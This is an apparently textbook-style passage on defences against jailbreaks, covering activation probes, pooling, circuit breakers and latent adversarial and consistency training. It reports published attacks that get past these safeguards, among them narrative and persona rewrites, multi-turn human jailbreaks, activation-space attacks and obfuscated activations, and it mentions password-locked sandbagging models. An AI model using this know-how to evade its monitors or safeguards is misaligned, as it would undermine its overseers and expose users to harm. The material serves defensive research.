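Some researchers also hope that a probe can detect harm that the wording hides. If a model answers a vague question about a drink stall with a lemonade recipe, for example, it may represent lemonade internally before it writes the word. Whether a probe can detect this depends as much on its training examples as on what the model computes.

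### A linear probe on three numbers

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant and $z$ is the raw score. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

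Suppose a tiny model has only three numbers per token, and the probe has weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and a constant of $-1$. At the end of "How do I make lemonade?" the activation is $(1.5, 0.2, 0.8)$, and at the end of "How do I make a lemon tart?" it is $(0.3, 1.0, 0.4)$. The scores are:

$$z_{\text{lemonade}} = 3.0 - 0.2 + 0.4 - 1 = 2.2, \qquad z_{\text{tart}} = 0.6 - 1.0 + 0.2 - 1 = -1.2$$

These convert to probabilities of 0.90 and 0.23, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the lemonade question and pass the other.

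To find the weights, the developer runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model doesn't change. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the harmless examples from the average of the harmful ones, which is how Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction. Either way, the weights define a direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

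Real probes have far more weights. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of Gemini, while Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from every layer, which takes about 188,000 weights in their 46-layer example.

A linear probe can only add up evidence. If two ingredients are harmless separately but dangerous together, the probe can detect the danger only if the model already represents the combination. Some developers put a small neural network before the final sum so that the probe can detect such combinations itself.

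### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe that reads a whole prompt produces a score for every token, and the developer has to combine, or pool, these into one. If $s_j$ is the score at token $j$ of $n$, two simple choices are the mean and the maximum:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_j\, s_j$$

A moving average falls between the two. It updates a running score at each token and takes the highest value the running score reaches:

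$$m_j = \alpha\, s_j + (1-\alpha)\, m_{j-1}$$

Kramár and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so each new token counts for half. A similar method, the rolling mean, averages every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

Here $y_j$ is the token's activation after a small neural network has processed it. The learned vector $v$ gives the token's score, and the learned vector $q$ gives its weight. Larger attention probes add up several such terms.

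Suppose a user hides a 20-token request for a lemonade recipe in other text. Each of the 20 tokens scores 4 and every other token scores −2. An attention probe gives each of the 20 tokens 150 times the weight of any other token. The last column of the table shows a harmless prompt in which one unusual token happens to score 4.

| Pooling method | Request in a 40-token prompt | Request in a 900,000-token prompt | Harmless 900,000-token prompt with one odd token |
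|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 4.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Rolling mean of ten tokens | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.4 |

In the long prompt, the request raises the mean by only about 0.0001. Ordinary differences between prompts are much larger, so no threshold could detect it. The attention probe has the same problem at this length. The 20 tokens get over 99% of the weight in the short prompt but only 0.3% in the long one, because the other 900,000 tokens together outweigh them.

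The maximum doesn't depend directly on length, but it gives the harmless prompt the same score as a real request because of one odd token. Longer prompts are also more likely to contain such a token. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored this high at random, about 0.04% of harmless 40-token prompts would contain one, and so would nearly every harmless 900,000-token prompt. The moving average and the rolling mean need several high scores close together to produce a high result, so in this example a threshold of 2 would separate the two requests from the harmless prompt.

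### Training a probe to score unfinished answers

Like the streaming response classifier, the probe Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude is trained on one label per exchange. A loss that weighted every token equally would therefore raise the probe's scores on the harmless openings that lemonade and lemon tart recipes share.

Cunningham and colleagues change the loss so that the tokens with the highest scores count most:

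$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t \cdot \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label, BCE is the same penalty the streaming response classifier uses, and $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over recent tokens. The constant $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how much extra weight the loss gives to high scores.

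Suppose a probe is being trained to flag lemonade recipes, and it gives one recipe a score of −3 at three points in the opening, where lemons are squeezed, then 2 and 3 once the sugar and water appear. If all five points count equally, the opening accounts for 1.83 of an average penalty of 1.86, so training would mostly teach the probe to flag lemon squeezing. With the new weights, the opening adds less than 0.02, so training barely changes its low scores.

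The same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. If the probe scores a lemon tart recipe −3 at four points and 2 at one, that one point gets 97% of the weight, and the penalty rises from 0.46 under equal weights to 2.07. This suits a detector that stops the answer at the first flag. Cunningham and colleagues note that weighting by confidence in either direction would not work, because it would penalize the probe for confidently scoring a harmless opening as harmless when the answer later becomes harmful.

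A loss that concentrates on the highest scores could end up concentrating on flukes. To prevent this, the team averages the scores over a window of $M = 16$ tokens during training:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

One odd token then has little effect, while a harmful passage still stands out because it should produce a run of high scores. In deployment, the team replaces the window with a moving average, so the software stores only one number between tokens. Smoothing also delays detection. If the scores jump from −3 to 3 when a recipe turns to lemonade, a 16-token average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth high-scoring token.

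The team also trained probes with only one of these two changes and with neither. The probe with neither let through the most attacks. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best.

### A probe against a fine-tuned classifier

To compare probes with text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used in classifier training. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

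Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, less often than against a small text classifier and about as often as against a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. At the same threshold on ordinary chat, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did, which matters for a service used by many chemists or biologists.

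This is nearly a fair test of whether activations help, because both kinds of detector covered the prompt and the answer so far. But the probe read the activations of a Sonnet model, and Anthropic's Sonnet models are larger than its Haiku models, so part of the probe's success may come from model size. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of the attacks also differed more than those of two text classifiers, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data, which suggests that the activations contained extra information.

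The test was static, meaning it used existing attempts that nobody could adjust to get past the probe. The team cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result gives little evidence of how the probe handles very long prompts. They counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared, which they acknowledge may understate the attack success rate.

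### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their main concern was very long prompts. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on requests placed before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

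The table compares five of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to classify the same inputs. The known jailbreaks are published tricks applied to short attack requests, and the narrative attacks are the requests that a model rewrote as stories.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
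|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99% | 70% | 48% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 2% | 3% | 14% | 13.6% | 75% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 2% | 43% | 0.0% | 3% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 5% | 11% | 28% | 1.7% | 7% |
| Selected probe | 3% | 2% | 42% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 9% | 21% | 0.7% | 20% |

The mean probe and the plain attention probe missed most of the long attacks, as expected, because a long prompt dilutes the signal. The selected probe applies attention within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest window's score. It missed few of the long attacks, even though it was trained without any long examples. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed even fewer, 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much to train.

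The moving-average probe has the lowest miss rates in the table for long and narrative attacks, but it is the wrong choice because it also flagged about one in seven ordinary long prompts and three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The team had set its threshold on short prompts. A long text gives the running score more chances to reach a high value, so the same threshold is much easier to cross.

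The mean probe missed 14% of short attack requests in plain form and 70% once a jailbreak had altered them. The attention probe, which read activations from the same model, missed only 2% of the altered requests. The activations therefore still held enough evidence to detect nearly all of these attacks, but the simple average failed to extract it. The selected probe missed fewer jailbroken requests than plain ones (2% against 9%), possibly because the published jailbreaks are so recognisable that they make a request easier to detect.

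A probe's design mattered more than luck in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points. On their weighted error measure, a typical run of the best design scored 2.5%, and a typical run of the mean probe scored 6.4%. Picking the best run of a given design usually lowered the error by only about 0.3 percentage points. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. It arrived on its own at designs that pool by taking maximums.

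The selected probe missed 42% of narrative attacks, twice as many as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both detectors depend on the same underlying model. In this study, these attacks come closest to testing whether activations reveal an attack that the wording hides. The prompted model probably did better because it can use all its computation to decide whether the text is an attack, while the probe uses only what one middle layer has computed on the way to an answer.

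The gap depends partly on how the probe's scores are pooled. When the team pooled them by maximums instead, the same type of probe missed 23% of narrative attacks, almost matching the prompted model. The team chose a different version because this one's results varied more. The study covers only prompts and only cyberattacks, but Google has used its findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

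### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A probe trained to predict refusals would be a poor jailbreak detector, because a jailbreak succeeds when the model doesn't refuse. A useful probe needs a sign of harm that remains in the model's internal state even when the model doesn't refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) present evidence that such a sign exists in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

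One study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds formatting tokens after the user's text. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the end of the formatting tokens, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. A probe meant to detect harmful requests may therefore detect refusal instead if it reads activations a few tokens too late.

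To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although that direction makes models refuse ordinary requests.

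The second half of this result is harder to interpret because a refusal might also begin with "No". In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers suggest that the refusal direction mainly triggers refusal words, and they leave open whether models have a deeper concept of declining to answer. The evidence for a separate harmfulness signal doesn't depend on that question.

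Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues used this to build Latent Guard, a detector that checks whether an instruction's activations lie closer to those of harmful or harmless examples. On prompts that had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen2 model through persuasion, it was right 75% of the time, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 is a weak baseline, since it also missed 78% of the harmful prompts in Young's tests. The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction did, so a probe trained on questions about weapons may not recognise questions about fraud.

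Other jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal too. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B under three kinds of attack. When the attack gave the model a persona, the harmfulness signal stayed high while the model read the prompt. Rewording the request pushed that signal below its usual level for harmless prompts. Disguising the request as code lowered both signals, and the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

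The harmfulness signal returned once the model began to answer. For the persona and rewording attacks, it became about as strong as in plainly harmful answers. For the code attack, it was weaker but still distinguishable from the signal in harmless text. A probe on prompt tokens would probably miss some attacks that a probe during generation could catch. However, Chua and colleagues report average positions for groups of prompts and answers, not a detector's miss rate. They also measured each type of attack at the answer token where its signal was strongest, which a detector couldn't know in advance.

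### Danger without dangerous words

A probe that only picks up suspicious words has little advantage over a word list. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates harm from wording, so word lists can't work. They study instructions to household robots, such as "microwave an egg", in which every word is harmless but the physical result would be dangerous. They call these instructions physical jailbreaks, though they aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense because nobody is tricking a model into going against its training.

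The researchers paired 48 objects with 38 places to put them and kept 650 pairs, balanced so that each object and each place appeared in both safe and unsafe instructions. They put these pairs into varied sentence frames to make 10,000 instructions. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUC of 49.7%, no better than guessing, and so did a probe on the model's input layer, before any attention step had combined the words.

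A probe on layer 25 of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, reached 90.5% when the same combinations appeared in training and testing. That figure is misleading because a probe can score well by memorising combinations. When the researchers reassigned the safe and unsafe labels so that they had nothing to do with physics, a probe trained on those labels still reached 73.5%. On combinations absent from training, the probe trained on the original labels reached 71.8%, and the one trained on the reassigned labels reached 39.8%.

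This is good evidence that the model computes something about physical danger that can't be inferred from single words, and that a linear probe can read part of it. It doesn't show that the probe would make a usable detector, because on a fixed set of 2,000 instructions it flagged 35% of the safe ones and missed 31% of the unsafe ones. The researchers also chose layer 25 using the easier test, so the 71.8% may be slightly too high.

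Prompted Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters did worse overall than the probe because they flagged 71% to 89% of safe instructions. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled instructions of the same type, while the prompted models were given no examples. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same instructions might have done as well or better.

The study also shows that a probe can miss kinds of danger it wasn't trained on. In a separate test on household tasks, the team trained probes only on instructions with openly dangerous wording. On Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, the probes caught at least 87% of such instructions but only 20% to 33% of those whose danger was physical.

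### Probes that learn the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven open models to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets.

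Three further experiments show what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% on the original datasets, usually above 95%. High accuracy there doesn't require any understanding of harm.
- The team had a model replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the model also changed the phrasing, they correctly passed 83% to 100%.
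- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), the probes flagged 40% to 80%.

Under the lemonade ban, such a probe might flag "How do I make tea?" because most of the forbidden questions began with "How do I make". It might also miss a request for lemonade phrased as a story.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also asked three of the same models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right at least 96% of the time, even on the datasets where the probes had failed, so they could still recognise harm. This resembles the Gemini result, where the prompted model caught many more narrative attacks than the selected probe.

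The researchers' conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing is too strong. They base it on finding the same failure with three types of classifier and at early, middle and late layers. But all these probes were trained on harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so they could succeed by recognising each dataset's style, the shortcut that *When Benchmarks Lie* describes. The physical-danger study removed that shortcut by balancing the words in its data, and its probe then learned something about danger. Kramár and colleagues trained on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and their selected probe flagged about 7% of such questions in testing.

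Even a method with no training can respond to style. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, convert the activations at a middle layer into a rough prediction of the next token, then measure how uncertain that prediction is:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. $H_t$ is low when one token is very likely and high when many are about equally likely. The detector checks whether uncertainty tends to rise or fall through the prompt.

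The best version of this measure, which tracked how often uncertainty moved in the expected direction, had an average AUC of 94% for Llama and Qwen models and 76% for Google's Gemma on six pairings of harmful and ordinary prompts. When the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the averages fell to about 35% for Llama and Qwen and 44% for Gemma. Guessing would give 50%, so the measure tended to rate the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it tracks the structure of a prompt rather than its harmfulness. They didn't check whether any prompt got harmful help from a model, so the high scores are evidence that the measure can recognise types of request, not that it can catch successful jailbreaks.

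Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, report clear differences between the activations of jailbreak prompts and harmless ones in eight models, often starting in the early layers. In a Llama model stripped of its refusal training, they then skipped the layers that showed the strongest signs of a jailbreak for each prompt. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks but also disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

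Their jailbreaks consisted mainly of role-play and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, and included no program-optimised attacks. A text classifier could recognise much of this wording too, so the result doesn't show that activations reveal anything hidden. With only 100 prompts of each kind, the test can't measure the low false positive rates that a large service needs. A probe could disrupt none of 100 harmless prompts and still have a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate Cunningham and colleagues used to set their thresholds.

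An operator can check a probe for these problems without knowing how it works inside. They can train a word-count classifier on the same examples. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the results don't show that reading activations helps. They can also rewrite harmful test prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, as Wang, Wei and colleagues did, and count how many the probe still flags. If the probe is meant to enforce a ban on discussing lemonade, for example, the operator could take typical questions about lemonade and replace "lemonade" with "iced tea".

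## Circuit breakers and other training on internal representations

Developers can train a probe to read a model's activations, or they can train the model itself so that its activations interfere with a harmful answer. The circuit breaker is the best-known method of the second kind. Under the lemonade ban, a jailbroken model with a circuit breaker might begin "Squeeze the juice of four lemons" and then produce gibberish, because training has disrupted the activations it needs to write the rest of the recipe.

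Circuit breakers don't flag the exchange, so they aren't a form of detection. The operator gets no log entry, has nothing to send for review, and can't tell if one user has triggered the circuit breaker fifty times in a week. The operator also has no threshold to adjust, so if harmless questions about lemons start to produce gibberish, the developer has to retrain the model. The developer may only hear about the problem from users.

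A circuit breaker adds no computation to each answer, and there is no separate classifier for an attacker to get past or for someone to remove from the pipeline. This matters most for open-weight models, because a circuit breaker, unlike a detector, is built into the weights.

### How a circuit breaker works

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from the idea that a harmful answer depends on much the same activations whatever prompt led to it. If so, a developer who disrupts those activations doesn't have to anticipate every attack. The training uses two sets of text:

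- **The circuit breaker set** contains harmful requests and answers, written by a model without refusal training.
- **The retain set** contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that look harmful.

For models that already refuse harmful requests, such as Llama 3, the team removes the requests from the circuit breaker set and keeps the harmful answers, because a request may lead the model to represent a refusal instead of the harmful content. The team also adds refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's ability to refuse. In one comparison, leaving these refusals out lowered the average attack success rate from 2.5% to 0.6% but made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

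Training compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy that is learning. Each step goes as follows:

1. Both copies process harmful examples. The rerouting loss measures how closely the learning copy's activations still point in the original direction.
2. Both copies process harmless examples. The retain loss measures how far the learning copy's activations have moved.
3. The software adjusts the learning copy to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

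If $h$ is an activation in the original model and $h'$ is the matching one in the learning copy, the losses are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Because the loss uses the maximum of the cosine and 0, it can't be reduced further by turning a harmful activation past a right angle to its original direction.

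Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a lemonade recipe produces $(3, 4)$ in both copies before training, so the cosine is 1. If training moves the learning copy's activation to $(4, 0)$, the cosine falls to $12/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$. At $(4, -3)$ it reaches 0. The activation for a lemon tart recipe should stay the same. If it drifts from $(2, 1)$ to $(2.3, 1.4)$, the retain loss is 0.5.

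The weights on the two losses change over the $T$ steps of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + c_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and train for 150 steps. The table shows how much weight the same two errors, a cosine of 0.6 for lemonade and a drift of 0.5 for the tart, would get at different points in training.

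| Point in training | $c_s$ | $c_r$ | Total loss | Share due to the tart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0% |
| Halfway | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.75 | 22% |
| End | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 45% |

Early training therefore focuses on disrupting harmful activations, and later training focuses more on preserving harmless ones. The whole process took 20 minutes on one data-centre chip.

Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of the recipe. The team applies the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and leaves the later layers unchanged. The later layers then receive activations unlike those they normally turn into a recipe, which probably explains the gibberish. In some of the team's examples, the activations changed direction before the model had written anything. In others, the model began a harmful answer and became incoherent partway through.

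### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two open models on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks. The table gives attack success rates for some of their ten tests.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breaker | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
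| Another model rewrites the request | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker edits the activations to prevent refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The circuit breaker helped even when the attacker edited the activations to prevent refusal, much as Arditi and colleagues did, which makes sense because a circuit breaker can disrupt a harmful answer after refusal has failed. It also resisted more kinds of attack than a version of Mistral trained specifically against GCG. GCG attacks succeeded against that version 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against the model with the circuit breaker, but rewritten requests succeeded 59.9% of the time.

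The models' scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, the refusal rate, which includes gibberish responses, rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. The increase for Llama is about ten times the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues reported for their classifiers on Claude.ai. The circuit breaker covers many more kinds of harm, and the two teams used different traffic, but an increase of four percentage points would still be a serious problem for a large service.

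The team also tried the method on an agent. When they forced it to begin its response with a particular tool call, the agent carried out 82% of harmful requests without a circuit breaker and 14% with one. The circuit breaker didn't lower its score on a standard test of tool use.

### Circuit breakers compared with probes

Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same two datasets to see whether reading the activations would work as well as changing them. Each probe checked every token of the answer, and if it flagged any, the software replaced the answer with a refusal. The team set the thresholds so that the probes and the circuit breakers blocked about the same share of WildChat requests. The table shows average attack success rates over five tests.

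| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe with a small neural network | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breaker | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The circuit breaker did best on average, although the neural-network probe beat it in two of the five tests on Mistral. The probes had an easier test, because the attackers didn't know to avoid them. But the probes were basic. They read a single layer and stopped the answer after one high-scoring token, without the smoothing that Cunningham and colleagues later found useful. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a circuit breaker would beat a well-designed probe.

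An operator can combine circuit breakers with a probe that monitors the model's activations. Zou and colleagues observed that a triggered circuit breaker changes the activations sharply, so a probe could detect the change, stop the answer and tell the user why. The probe would also give the operator a log of these events, but it would bring back a separate component that someone could leave out.

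### Human testers and long conversations

Most of the original tests used automated attacks, and all used single-turn conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers chat with defended models over several turns. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same one. The testers got harmful help from the Llama model with a circuit breaker on 51.7% of 240 requests, compared with 8.3% for six automated attacks combined.

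The testers also tried Cygnet, a Llama model from Gray Swan AI that combines a circuit breaker with related methods. In Zou and colleagues' tests, nine of ten attacks on Cygnet had a success rate of 0%. The human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, more often than against the simpler circuit breaker. A defence's ranking against automated attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it resists human attackers.

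Cygnet also shows the value of flagging when a circuit breaker triggers. Its chat website ended the conversation when this happened, but the version for software developers let the conversation continue. Li and colleagues tested the developer version and found another 17 requests that worked only after the circuit breaker had triggered. Counting those would raise the success rate to 77.5%.

Some testers thought that particular words triggered the gibberish, which suggests that the model had partly learned to react to vocabulary. One warned that people with legitimate questions about a sensitive subject would often get gibberish in reply.

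Li and colleagues sent their results to the defences' developers before publishing them. The results from human attackers challenge the idea behind the method, that harmful answers depend on similar activations whatever the attack. They don't contradict Zou and colleagues' measurements, because that team claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They ran automated attacks that gradually lead a conversation towards a harmful goal, and 54.2% succeeded against the Llama model with a circuit breaker. They then took five successful conversations they had produced by hand and measured the activations on the final harmful answer while varying what came before it. After a direct request, the activations moved towards those of harmful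 training examples. After the full conversation, the activations for the same answer mostly overlapped with harmless ones.

A harmful answer at the end of a long, innocuous conversation may produce activations similar to those of the earlier conversation, so a circuit breaker may miss it. Probes can have the same problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on single-turn examples and got over 99% accuracy on similar examples. But when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation, the probes generally classified fewer of the final answer's tokens as harmful. The five conversations tested are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a harmful answer needn't have recognisably harmful activations.

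The obvious remedy is to add multi-turn conversations to the circuit breaker training set. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B against three automated multi-turn attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 39% to 9%, but the average refusal rate on four collections of harmless prompts meant to provoke mistaken refusals rose from 9% to 35%.

Lu and colleagues traced the mistaken refusals to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as the health effects of a drug. The activations for these questions lie close to those for harmful ones, so the team added a third loss that pushes the two groups apart. Mistaken refusals then fell to 15%, and attacks still succeeded only 9% of the time. The method may do less well against unfamiliar conversations, because one of the three attacks came from the same earlier work as the multi-turn training data and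 no human testers took part.

### Attackers who have the weights

Someone with a model's weights can feed it arbitrary lists of numbers in place of the ones that real tokens produce. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for such an attack on their two models. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and reached 100% on both. Part of the increase came from checking up to 20 answers per request, and without that the rates were 57% and 52%.

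Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded 100% of the time against three ordinary models, so the weakness isn't specific to circuit breakers. They consider the attack unrealistic against hosted models and mainly relevant to open-weight ones. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that a related attack succeeded 95% of the time against a circuit breaker, and suggests that the attack works by making harmful activations unrecognisable to the defence.

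These results weaken the case for relying on circuit breakers in open-weight models. The safeguard comes with the weights, but access to the weights also gives an attacker everything needed for the strongest known attacks on it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats this work as the standard that any new defence based on activations has to meet.

Circuit breakers do resist some cruder tampering. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the user gives a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability in an ordinary password-locked model. It recovered none in a model with a circuit breaker, because the later layers disrupted the edited activations again each time the model ran. Attacks tailored to each input can still succeed, according to the paper.

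### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to behave well anyway. Searching for attack prompts takes a lot of computation, and the model may learn to resist only that kind of prompt. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations instead. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps:

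$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(h+\delta),\ \text{harmful answer}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(h+\delta^*),\ \text{refusal}\big)$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations on the prompt, $g$ is the rest of the model, and $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to write the given text. The first step finds a small change $\delta^*$ to the activations that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. The second step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses despite the change.

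Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with refusal training and a similar method that alters the model's input layer. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of an attack that writes the start of the answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% for refusal training alone. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In a separate test on Llama 2, the combination needed over 700 times less computation than training against GCG prompts, and it resisted most attacks at least as well.

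Li and colleagues' human testers succeeded on 75.4% of requests against a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, while the automated attacks succeeded on 10.0%. Training against small changes to the activations may not protect a model against the large changes that a long conversation can produce.

### Activation Consistency Training

A circuit breaker pushes harmful activations away from their original direction. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) instead pulls the activations of a disguised request towards those of the same request in plain words. If the model refuses a harmful question but answers it when it is part of a story, ACT trains the model to process the story as it would the plain question.

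Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced the method, and Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, adapted it to models that write out their reasoning. The loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t \in S} \big\lVert h'_{\ell,t}(\text{disguised}) - h_{\ell,t}(\text{plain}) \big\rVert^2$$

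Here $h$ comes from the original model and $h'$ from the model being trained. The sum covers every layer $\ell$ and the tokens $S$ shared at the end of both prompts. A plain question and a story may end in different words, so $S$ is usually just the six or so formatting tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of such a sequence cluster by whether the model will refuse, which may be why training on so few tokens is enough.

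ACT needs pairs of prompts but no examples of harmful answers. The model must already refuse the plain request, because otherwise ACT would teach it to comply consistently. Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs for each model, along with 100 harmless prompts whose activations the training is meant to preserve.

The main alternative trains the model on text, teaching it to give the disguised request the same response it gave the plain one. Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. Jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after text training and 38.1% after ACT. However, the model trained with ACT answered more of the harmless prompts that looked harmful, 88.3% compared with 75.5% after text training.

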